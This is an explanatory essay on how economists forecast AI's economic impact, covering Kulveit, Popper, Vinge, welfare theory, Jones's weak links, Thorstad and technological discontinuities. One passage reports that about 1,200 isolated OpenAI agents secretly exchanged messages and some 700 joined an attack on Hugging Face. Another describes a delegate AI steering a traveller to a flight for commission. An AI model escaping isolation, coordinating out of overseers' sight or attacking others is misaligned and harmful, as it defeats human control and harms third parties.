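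So economists can use standard tools and still predict large changes. Those who predict little change have usually assumed that AI will leave important tasks to people, and Cunningham thinks many of them are really forecasting a world without AGI. But he finds one case that fits Kulveit's description well. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts considered a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected it to add only 1.5 percent to GDP growth through 2050, compared with a scenario of slow progress.

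### Ten questions at 60 percent

Kulveit puts a number on the danger of leaving assumptions unexamined. Suppose a forecast depends on ten questions like the ones above, and each has a 60 percent chance of turning out the way economists usually assume. The chance that all ten do is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

so the forecast holds in about 0.6 percent of possible futures. He offers these figures only as an illustration, and the arithmetic is correct. But it also requires the ten answers to be independent, and it requires a single unusual answer to be enough to overturn the forecast.

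The assumptions are probably not independent, because several could fail for the same reason. AIs with goals of their own might consume, own capital and threaten human property, while AIs that remained tools might do none of these things. Suppose there is an even chance that AIs remain tools, and that each question has a 90 percent chance of the usual answer if they do and a 30 percent chance if they don't. Each question still has a 60 percent chance of the usual answer overall, but the chance of ten usual answers is about 17 percent, nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure.

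Dependence between assumptions can also make a forecast less likely to be right. Kulveit says that some economists combine assumptions that conflict, for instance by treating AIs as capital that owners can copy at will while relying on comparative advantage, which requires that an AI busy with one job be unavailable for another. If two assumptions cannot both hold, a forecast that depends on both cannot be right.

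He also defines a crucial consideration as one that can flip the result, but counts each one as if it certainly would. If an unusual answer overturned the forecast only one time in four, the forecast would have a 90 percent chance of surviving each question and about a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten. The number of crucial questions also depends on the forecast. Hanson's prediction about wages depends on cheap copying and open competition, but it is the same whether or not ems count as consumers. His prediction that human shareholders will live well also depends on somebody enforcing their property rights.

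Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and with Kulveit's numbers the most likely set is still the one in which everything turns out as usual. A future with one particular surprise and everything else as usual has a chance of about 0.4 percent. The calculation is a good reason to distrust any detailed scenario, including exotic ones.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Kulveit thinks we might choose better assumptions if we worked harder at it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no amount of work would let anyone predict the course of history. His targets included Marxists who believed that scientific laws showed capitalism to be doomed. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his reasoning. The growth of knowledge influences history, and nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know,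 because anyone who could predict it would know it already.

Popper thought this was a strictly logical refutation. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had worked out his main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historical prophecy was a poor method.

A Mises Wire article replies that Popper's argument works only because he defines "future knowledge" as things that people will know later but do not know now. By that definition nobody knows them now, but the definition cannot show that there will be any such things. The article compares Popper to a professor who announces that his students are bound to miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but a well-prepared class could still get full marks.

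People can also foresee an invention in outline. Some predicted television in the early twentieth century with no idea how to build a set, and Hanson can describe an em without knowing how to scan a brain. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, had already said that Popper was premature in announcing the collapse of historicism.

Mises Wire's writer would still bet that unexpected discoveries will keep shaping history, as they always have. This weaker claim rests on experience rather than logic, but it gives forecasters reason enough to worry. It does not make everything unpredictable, though. American incomes stayed on their 2 percent growth trend through a century and a half of such discoveries, so some quantities seem to depend little on which discoveries people make.

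Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought prediction would fail for a different reason: the minds making the discoveries would no longer be human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, meaning "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought the best analogy was with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected the next step to be as large. He thought science fiction writers had felt the effect first. They used to set their incomprehensible futures millions of years ahead, but now found "an opaque wall across the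 future" much closer to the present.

Speed alone would not make a mind impossible for us to predict. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind run very fast would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. He calls a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly" superhuman. Hanson's fast ems are of this kind, which may be why he can say so much about them.

Although Vinge says that our models will have to be discarded, he also relies on economic logic. He predicts that bans on superhuman AI will fail, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He expects developers who build strict safety rules into their machines to lose out to developers who do not. He even predicts that after superhuman AI arrives, there will be plenty of niches for machines of human-level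 ability, some of them as parts of larger minds. He presumably thinks that a superhuman mind would have more valuable uses for its time than processing signals, which is an argument from opportunity cost.

Neither Popper nor Vinge rules out predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow". Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* explains that Popper accepted predictions such as "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B. He objected to the unconditional prophecy that A will happen. In the preface where he announced his refutation, he allowed that economists can test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Krugman's result about interstellar trade is conditional in this way. It specifies which clock a merchant should use if Trantor has a bond market, but doesn't predict whether Trantor will have one.

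Vinge's argument limits what such a prediction can cover. A shopkeeper who does not understand a physicist's work can still predict that she will buy the cheaper of two identical kettles, but he cannot predict what she will want after her next discovery, or whether she will see a difference between two kettles that look identical to him.

The weaker form of Popper's argument bears on how long the conditions will last. For example, one discovery about how to edit brains could end Hanson's scenario, and faster research would probably bring that discovery sooner. A prediction that would have stayed useful for decades at the present pace of research might be obsolete in a year or two.

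### Economists who widen their models

Kulveit thinks economists have two sound ways to proceed. They can build a narrow model and mark clearly where it stops applying, roughly as Hanson and Krugman did, or they can follow the important questions wherever they lead, even into government and military technology. He objects when people do narrow work and present it as broad. Such papers are often careful, he says, but the blog posts and tweets about them reach more people and leave out the hedges. He wishes more than five or ten economists were working seriously on the subject, and wants them to say whether the AIs in their models are agents, whether they consume or own capital, and what sort of government they live under.

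Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, considers the question about government in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He warns that the nineteenth century may be a misleading guide. Motors replaced human muscle, but electric circuits carried information quickly over long distances, which made human brains more useful. Over the twentieth century, a growing share of people found work processing information for large organisations. Myerson thinks these workers formed a literate middle class that may have helped democracy spread.

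AI, by contrast, substitutes for human intelligence. Myerson recalls that the covid pandemic divided workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. A networker receives text, data and images through a screen, applies expertise and sends back the same kinds of material. Developers could in principle train an AI to do any such job, given enough examples of experts doing it. Administration would become cheaper, and fewer people could end up directing larger organisations.

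This answers the question about firms that Kulveit left open, and Myerson reaches it with ordinary ideas about substitutes and wage costs. The conclusion undermines economists' usual assumption that political institutions will protect property, because they may not do so if power becomes concentrated enough to weaken them. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to pay for human education. Firms may prefer to invest in machines because people who learn new skills can demand higher wages, and people have less reason to study if employers pay less for intelligence.

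AI might also shift power toward citizens. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario, in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, and a bad one that resembles *1984*. AI could make administration cheaper for rulers and fact-checking cheaper for citizens at the same time, and we cannot tell from economic theory which would matter more. Myerson calls all current predictions about AI's disruptive effects, including his own, informed speculation.

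Other writers have returned to the theory economists use to judge whether an outcome is good. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leads to a Pareto-efficient allocation, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. To prove it, suppose another feasible allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can be cheaper than their old one, or they could have bought it and used the money left over to get something better. The new allocation would therefore cost more than everything the economy has, so it isn't feasible.

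The proof needs a list of the individuals whose welfare counts, and economists have usually assumed that the list contains only people. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes the list explicit by giving every AI system one of four labels. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses for someone else, and only that person's welfare counts. An agent's welfare counts because it makes its own economic decisions, and a welfare subject's counts because of a trait such as consciousness. Perrier does not claim that any current system has welfare.

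A delegate may want something different from the person it acts for, and Perrier writes the gap as

$$D(d) = U_d - W_{\pi(d)}$$

where $U_d$ is what delegate $d$ is trying to maximise and $W_{\pi(d)}$ is the welfare of the person it serves. If an AI travel agent scores an indirect flight at 100 because the airline pays commission, and the flight is worth 60 to the traveller, the gap is 40. (The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale.) Perrier also lets welfare depend on how free a choice was, so that satisfying a want that somebody else has induced is worth less than satisfying one's own.

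If prices, rights or rules cover every effect of this kind, the old proof still holds and the market outcome is efficient in the wider sense. If no AI has welfare and everyone's rights stay fixed, the result reduces to the familiar theorem. However, markets do not determine the labels, and an allocation that is efficient under one set of labels may be inefficient under another.

The second welfare theorem says that a government can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. It allows economists to treat fairness and efficiency as separate problems. In a sequel, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), Perrier lists seven conditions that the standard proof needs once some of the agents are superintelligent. One is a technical requirement about the range of possible outcomes. The others are close to Kulveit's worries:

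- The set of agents whose welfare counts has to stay fixed, or follow a fixed rule.
- The law has to protect directly any right that no payment could replace.
- If an AI's preferences change with the context, there has to be a stable rule for deciding which of them count.
- Nobody may manipulate other agents' preferences after the government has paid out the money and before trading starts.
- Copying, merging and self-modification have to be irrelevant to the outcome, or have a price or rules.
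- Institutions have to be able to verify that the result is the one they planned.

If a government pays everyone on Monday, and an AI persuades people to want something else before markets open on Tuesday, trading may produce an allocation that nobody planned. Or an AI might make 999 copies of itself just after officials finish listing the agents who are each due $1,000. The officials could not use the classical theorem to decide whether they owe the AI and its copies $1,000 or $1 million.

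These results preserve the mathematics, but the difficulty now lies in meeting their conditions. They specify what a government would have to control, but not whether it could, and Perrier calls the oversight of advanced AI an unsolved problem. They also concern whether an outcome is good, so they are of little use in forecasting what will happen.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, proposes changing what economists measure. Ruan does not expect scarcity to end. Energy, land, minerals, computing hardware, attention, care and trust may all remain scarce, so Robbins's definition of economics would still apply. But the usual measures of value could stop tracking what they are supposed to track. Wages would be a poor way to share out what machines produce, and something immensely useful might have a price close to zero. AI systems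 could satisfy wants they had created themselves. Output could rise while people's health, independence and trust in one another declined.

Ruan would judge a product or policy by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. Some minimum levels would be non-negotiable, so a large gain in income could not make up for, say, a collapse in health. Prices, profits and GDP would remain as partial signals. The theory contains no equations because Ruan thinks people should first settle whose flourishing counts, over what period, and who decides.

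Robbins kept such decisions out of economics by taking people's ends as given. Ruan brings them back in and so offers a standard for judging an economy after AGI, but does not predict what people in it will do.

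## The view that change will be gradual enough for history to guide

Kulveit concedes that economists were mostly right that the internet would not change the basic structure of the economy. Some people expect the same of AI. They rely less on theory than on the record of earlier technologies, which took decades to spread and never moved American growth far from 2 percent a year for long.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its usual name in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they call their expectations for AI's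 effect on labour more aggressive than those of most economists who study it.

### Why adoption takes time

Their argument depends on separating stages that people often group together as "AI progress". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists four. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters learn to use the product, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt to it.

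Faster research speeds up the first stage, but the later stages have their own speed limits. People take time to change how they work, and organisations take longer. Some changes also need many parties to act together, and these may not happen at all. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it.

Electricity is the standard historical case. A steam-powered factory gained little from swapping its engine for an electric motor. The gains came from putting small motors throughout the building, which required owners to reorganise production and sometimes move to a new site.

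Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of AI's record-breaking adoption confuses deployment with diffusion. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but that included software for transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. (These figures are old by the standards of this subject, and they describe much weaker systems than today's.)

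They also doubt that heavy use of AI always produces much value. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many pages, the lawyers are more productive but neither client is better off.

All of this is good evidence that change will be slower than the technology allows, but weaker evidence that it will be slow in absolute terms. In Cunningham's arithmetic, even very slow adoption led to enormous growth, because potential output had risen so much.

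Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore barely discussed recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI, which does the same in turn) in the original essay. But in a footnote to the guide they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) puts the condition in the main text of *What will be left for us to work on?*. He thinks the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement, though he adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November 2026 the two founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced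 that it would study the prospects of self-improvement as well as the bottlenecks.

### Jones's weak links

Even if adoption were instant, output might rise less than one would expect, because the tasks that AI does well depend on tasks that it does badly. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal became brittle in the cold and leaked, and better engines would not have prevented this.

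His simplest model has two tasks. With equal weights, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/X_1 + 1/X_2}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so a surplus of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. (Economists would say that the elasticity of substitution is one half. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the other, firms shift the mix towards it by only about 5 percent.)

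Imagine a company that must write software and find out what its customers need. It starts with one unit of each, so it produces one unit of output. AI then makes the software steadily cheaper, but finding out what customers need stays just as hard.

| Software written | Customer research | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 1 | 2 |

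Free and unlimited software merely doubles output, and most of that gain arrives by the time the company has ten times as much software as it started with. In general, making a task free multiplies output by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the task's share of total spending beforehand. In the example $s$ is one half. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so on this model an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2 percent richer.

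Jones uses his own profession, economics, as an example. An ordinary desktop computer is now almost a hundred million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, but economists are not a hundred million times as productive, because they still have to decide which matrix to invert before a computer can do it in an instant.

The model gives small numbers partly because it keeps workers in their current tasks. If the programmers in the example all moved to customer research and were just as good at it, the company would have two units of research, and output would be four instead of two. The elasticity matters even more. For an elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, the gain is $1/(1-s)$ raised to the power $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases that power from 1 to 4, so free software would multiply the company's output by sixteen instead of two. If $\sigma$ is 1 or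 more, the gain has no upper limit. Economists often choose 0.5, but nobody has measured how well AI's work will substitute for the tasks it can't yet do.

The same formula explains why Jones expects large effects eventually. Automating half of all work doubles output, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. If automation halved the work still left to people every 14 years, output would double every 14 years, which is growth of about 5 percent a year. In Jones's own, much fuller model, long-run growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Growth accelerates only once the vast majority of them are automated, according to the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, so most of the gain comes late.

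Jones also describes a future in which growth never accelerates. New ideas become harder to find in every field, so growth would have slowed long ago if electricity, the transistor and the internet had not arrived one after another. AI may be the next in that series. It would then matter a great deal even if growth stayed at 2 percent, because growth would have fallen without it. He thinks the outcome will probably be between this and a large acceleration.

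Jones and Tonetti present the fuller model in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They fit it to American data since the 1950s and, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attribute around half of past growth to automation. They assume that the tasks people automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs.

Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from the paper in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30 percent by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

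Jones has since helped to write something faster. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, consider three paths to 2030. On the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. On the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. (Jones has worked for Anthropic, an AI company, since the end of June 2026. He had finished the journal article before the company approached him.)

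So weak links limit what partial automation can achieve, but they don't guarantee gradual change. Predicting when change will come also requires a forecast of how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks. Weak links may also make harm arrive faster than benefits. Jones points out that where output depends on every link, an attacker needs to break only one, and a model that is superhuman at software but mediocre elsewhere could still hack the financial system.

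### Thorstad against the intelligence explosion

If AI could automate research on AI, it might learn the remaining tasks very quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt this. He argues against the strong claim that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

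He first asks for evidence to match the claim. People have extrapolated curves to infinity before. A famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. The historian Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini discuss, started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. These two failures show how convincing the steep part of a curve can look, though they don't show that such forecasts always fail.

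His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first no matter who is fishing, so replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the problem. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies spent so much more on research.

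AI in 2026 fits this pattern but doesn't settle the question. Progress was fast, but inputs also grew fast. Jones cites an estimate that the effective computing power used to train AI models grows about tenfold a year, with roughly a factor of four from more and better chips and a factor of 2.5 from better algorithms. Nobody can tell from this how fast AI would improve if inputs stopped growing.

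Thorstad says that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement, but his semiconductor figures suggest otherwise. Chips doubled in density about 21 times in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If AI did the research, and each doubling also doubled the amount of research AI could do, the next doubling would take 1.14 times the effort with twice the workforce, and so 57 percent of the time. Progress would accelerate despite diminishing returns. If the research became harder as quickly as drug research did, progress might well not accelerate. Whether AI research is more like semiconductor research or drug research is an empirical question that can't be settled with the fishing analogy.

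The calculation also assumes that research needs only researchers. Thorstad's third objection is that other inputs can become bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. This is Jones's formula again, with $s$ equal to 0.9. AI research needs chips, and chips need mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

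This objection has held up fairly well. AI now makes software engineers clearly more productive, but their employers still have to wait for chips and electricity. However, if research became ten times faster, ten years of progress would arrive in one, which would be too fast for anyone who wanted decades to adapt.

His fourth objection is that growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Most forecasters he cites expected Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, to end this decade or thought it had already ended. AI developers have got around the problem so far by buying more chips as well as better ones. That can't last forever, since a fourfold rise every year would mean a millionfold rise in ten years. But these limits only mean that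 growth must slow at some point, which could be well beyond human ability.

The fifth objection is about measurement. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that has grown exponentially.

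METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, now measures the length of software projects that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a human would need. Jones reports that this length rose from about 11 minutes in June 2024 to 12 hours two years later. The measure covers one kind of work, and completing longer projects is not the same as being more intelligent. But the chess evidence also has a problem, because ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic by design. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in that ratio. Whether ability has grown linearly or exponentially therefore depends largely on the scale used to measure it.

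Thorstad makes a good case against machines that become godlike within days. His argument supports the gradual view less than his title might suggest, because the economy could change abruptly without any such machine. He says himself that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, and that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Hanson's wage argument requires only a worker that is as good as a human and cheap to copy.

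### Thresholds of competence and coordination

An essay from Google DeepMind gives another, less reassuring reason why so little has changed so far. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that transformation depends on both how skilled AI systems are and how well they work together. They set out the mathematics in a paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

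The paper distinguishes competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to work with others. Its main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, as in Jones's example, so a coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI can therefore be more competent than each of these people working alone but less competent than they are as a team.

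Coordination determines how large a firm should be. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members also spend more time in meetings and lose details when they pass work on. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

where $c$ is the firm's average coordination. Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm has six people. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single AI firm can take over any market big enough to absorb what it makes. Thus a small improvement near the threshold changes industry far more than a large improvement well below it.

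Jobs can disappear just as abruptly. Suppose a copy of an AI costs 1 to run, and people can earn 1 elsewhere and will not work for less. The AI's skill stays at 4 for both tasks while its coordination slowly improves. A balanced human team produces 13.8 units per person. By the paper's formula, an AI-only firm of the best size produces about 12.2 units per copy when coordination is 0.80, 13.7 when it is 0.85 and 14.1 when it is 0.86. The small improvement from 0.85 to 0.86 makes the AI the cheaper producer. All twelve coders and writers then lose their jobs, because the human firms can't cut wages any further.

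Imas and colleagues contrast this with a firm that already employs people and AI together. As the AI's skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually lets its specialists go until none remain. That is only a 10 percent improvement in the AI, so gradual change may still be fast.

The jump is sharp partly because the model is simple. Every coder and writer has the same coordination and the same alternative wage, so they all become uncompetitive at the same moment. In a real economy, some would be better at their jobs or would accept lower pay, so firms would close over a range of AI ability. The model also compares only end states, leaving out the time it takes to set up a company or win customers. Imas and colleagues call their formula for firm size a little "ad hoc" and stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

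In a note announcing the essay, Imas expects AI's effects to show up in wages before employment or the structure of markets. In the essay's example, when an AI matches the average person in both competence and coordination, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. Even when AI surpasses everyone at everything, the specialists still find work in a small market because of comparative advantage. The essay limits this result to AI that has only just crossed that threshold.

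AI agents do not yet seem to have reached the coordination threshold. The paper cites tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they misunderstood one another or lost information when handing work over. OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, and Noam Brown, a researcher there, recently attributed less than a tenth of the latest breakthroughs to agents working together. He said that agents trained as a group easily fall into working independently instead of dividing the labour.

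In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The paper also counts this incident as a failure of coordination. It was certainly a failure of control, but hundreds of agents organised themselves around a shared goal without anyone asking them to. That seems to be evidence that they can coordinate on a large scale, if not yet on the work people give them.

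If AI-only firms become viable, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits will matter less. In their third and fourth stages, they assume that existing workers and organisations have to learn to use AI, but a company with no human staff has no old habits to change. It would still need customers, licences and somebody to hold liable. Governments could withhold the licences, which would slow the arrival of such companies far more in medicine or air traffic control than in software.

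## How often technology and growth have left their trends

Narayanan thinks his framework will hold for AI unless there is a discontinuity. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, tried to find out how common discontinuities have been. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers technologies from pyramids to superconductors.

### Records that jumped

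The researchers began with inventions that looked revolutionary, like Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and chose a measure for each, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. They worked out how fast the best result had been improving and how many years early each new record came. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a discontinuity of 95 years.

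They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They called a jump robust if they judged the old trend clear enough that the new record fell plainly outside it. Of the 39 large jumps they found, 14 were robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them (32 percent). It treats this figure as a rough upper bound because the researchers picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps. The figure also counts a jump anywhere in the period investigated, which ranged from a few years to centuries. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of a jump in any one trend over the next decade would be about 1 percent, though somebody following a hundred trends should expect to see one. The rate has probably risen, since nine of the ten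 events that produced these jumps happened after 1850.

The sizes of the jumps are much less certain than they appear, because they depend on which curve the researchers fitted to the earlier data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If power had been doubling every 500 years, that jump equals about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate on these rounded figures, or about 7,000 by AI Impacts' estimate, but it equals three million years if power had been rising in a straight line.

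Nuclear weapons would be a large discontinuity from either an exponential trend or a hyperbolic one (a curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date), but some cases are less clear. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the warships better.

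A technology can jump in performance without jumping in value for money. AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive energy per dollar from the first nuclear weapons, although it calls the evidence weak. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, enough to buy a large amount of TNT. But no aircraft of the time could have carried the thousands of tons of TNT needed to match one nuclear bomb. Tracking only the cost of explosives might therefore have missed the jump in 1945.

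The Atlantic telegraph improved something that people were already paying for, but only for some customers. Until 1858, the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts counts this as 2,085 years of progress. A merchant who wanted to report the price of cotton needed no more than that. At that speed, however, a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. If we instead measure the capacity of a line multiplied by its length, there was no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. (The first cable also failed after about a month. It took another eight years to get a second one working, mostly because Grace finds there was little support for trying.)

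Measures of a single product feature jumped far more often than measures closer to the product's purpose. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features, such as ship size or building height, and 11 had a large jump. Six others were closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per day or the strength of a chess program, and none had a large jump. The groups are small and the counts include jumps from unclear trends, but economic logic would lead us to expect this pattern. Designers can often improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others, but they usually don't because customers want those too.

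Two of the ten events look like exceptions of this kind. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. In both cases, technology allowed the jump, but costs and demand help explain why nobody had made it earlier or why nobody followed it up.

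Other jumps came from steady progress that passed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average until around 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft gained speed and range, and the first to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped suddenly, even though aircraft speed had not. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks someone following the trend in rockets could have predicted.

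This is the same mechanism as the coordination threshold in the Google DeepMind model, where a small improvement suddenly makes AI-only firms cheaper than human ones. A forecaster can predict such a jump only by watching the right trend, and in 1903 a shipowner had little reason to think that trend was the range of aircraft.

### Forecasting what things will cost

Ship sizes and altitude records are of limited use for predicting whether cultivated meat will be cheaper than beef in twenty years. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied costs directly in *How predictable is technological progress?* to find out how far ahead a simple extrapolation works and how wrong it is likely to be.

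Their model says that the cost of a technology tends to change by the same percentage every year, with random shocks on top:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is that year's shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 10 percent more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10 percent.

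A forecast can therefore go wrong in two ways. New shocks will happen, and the forecaster has only a rough estimate of $\mu$. If the estimate comes from the last $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

in units of the technology's estimated yearly variance. The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from shocks, which pile up one year at a time. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from getting the slope wrong, which does more damage the further ahead one looks. With $m=5$, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 200 for twenty. A typical error is the square root of these, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

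Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, wind turbines, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each past year, they forecast costs up to twenty years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, then checked the resulting 6,391 forecasts against actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the model predicted the size of the errors well.

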